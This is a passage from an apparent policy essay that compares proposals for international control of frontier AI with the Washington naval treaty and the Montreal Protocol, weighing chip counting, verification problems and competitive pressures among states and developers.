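R Street Institute also says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, compare past arms control with military AI and suggest a possible equivalent in specialised chips, which Plan A would also count. Because the largest models need thousands of these chips, a regime could still work if a few escaped its controls. But better algorithms make chips a worse measure than tonnage was. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given result halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, after three years the same chips could do work that once needed 16 times as many.

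Lamberth and Scharre point out that if a permitted system differs from a banned one only in its software, a state can change the software after inspectors leave. A battleship could not be altered this way. Coe and Vaynman similarly contrast warships with cyber weapons, since only warships are large objects that look different from their civilian counterparts. These comparisons suggest that counting large objects, as naval treaties did, could work for AI hardware but probably not for a model's capabilities.

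Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that arms control usually succeeds for weapons that aren't especially valuable. This would count against an agreement on frontier AI, but the Washington treaty is an exception. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) describes capital ships as the ultimate symbols of military power at the time. Two of Lamberth and Scharre's other findings fit the treaty better. An agreement is easier with few countries, and countries keep to it mainly because they fear that others will respond in kind, not because of its legal status. Japan lost that fear in the 1930s, and the treaty's legal force did not restrain it.

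Maurer and Maurer draw the tougher lesson that rivals negotiate seriously when they fear American power. They write mainly about nuclear weapons but include AI among the capabilities they say the United States should strengthen. Harding's threat did help produce the treaty, but it came with a detailed offer to scrap American ships, and Britain and Japan already wanted to spend less. Without those conditions, the same threat might have sped up the race.

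*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement on the danger, alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that addressed concerns about fairness. It suggests that similar arrangements could help countries or companies that AI safety measures would put at a disadvantage.

Researchers had warned about CFCs since 1974, but they had not yet confirmed the cause of the ozone hole over Antarctica when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. So negotiators don't necessarily have to wait for certainty about the dangers of AI. However, DuPont could sell a replacement for CFCs, while a company that gives up AGI for some years has no obvious product that would earn it as much.

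*The AI Risk Spectrum* cautions that AI develops faster than climate change and involves more immediate competition. The same differences matter when comparing AI with the ozone treaty. That treaty could allow developing countries a ten-year delay in complying because they used so few CFCs. An AI developer a few months behind the frontier would need only a small part of that time to take the lead.
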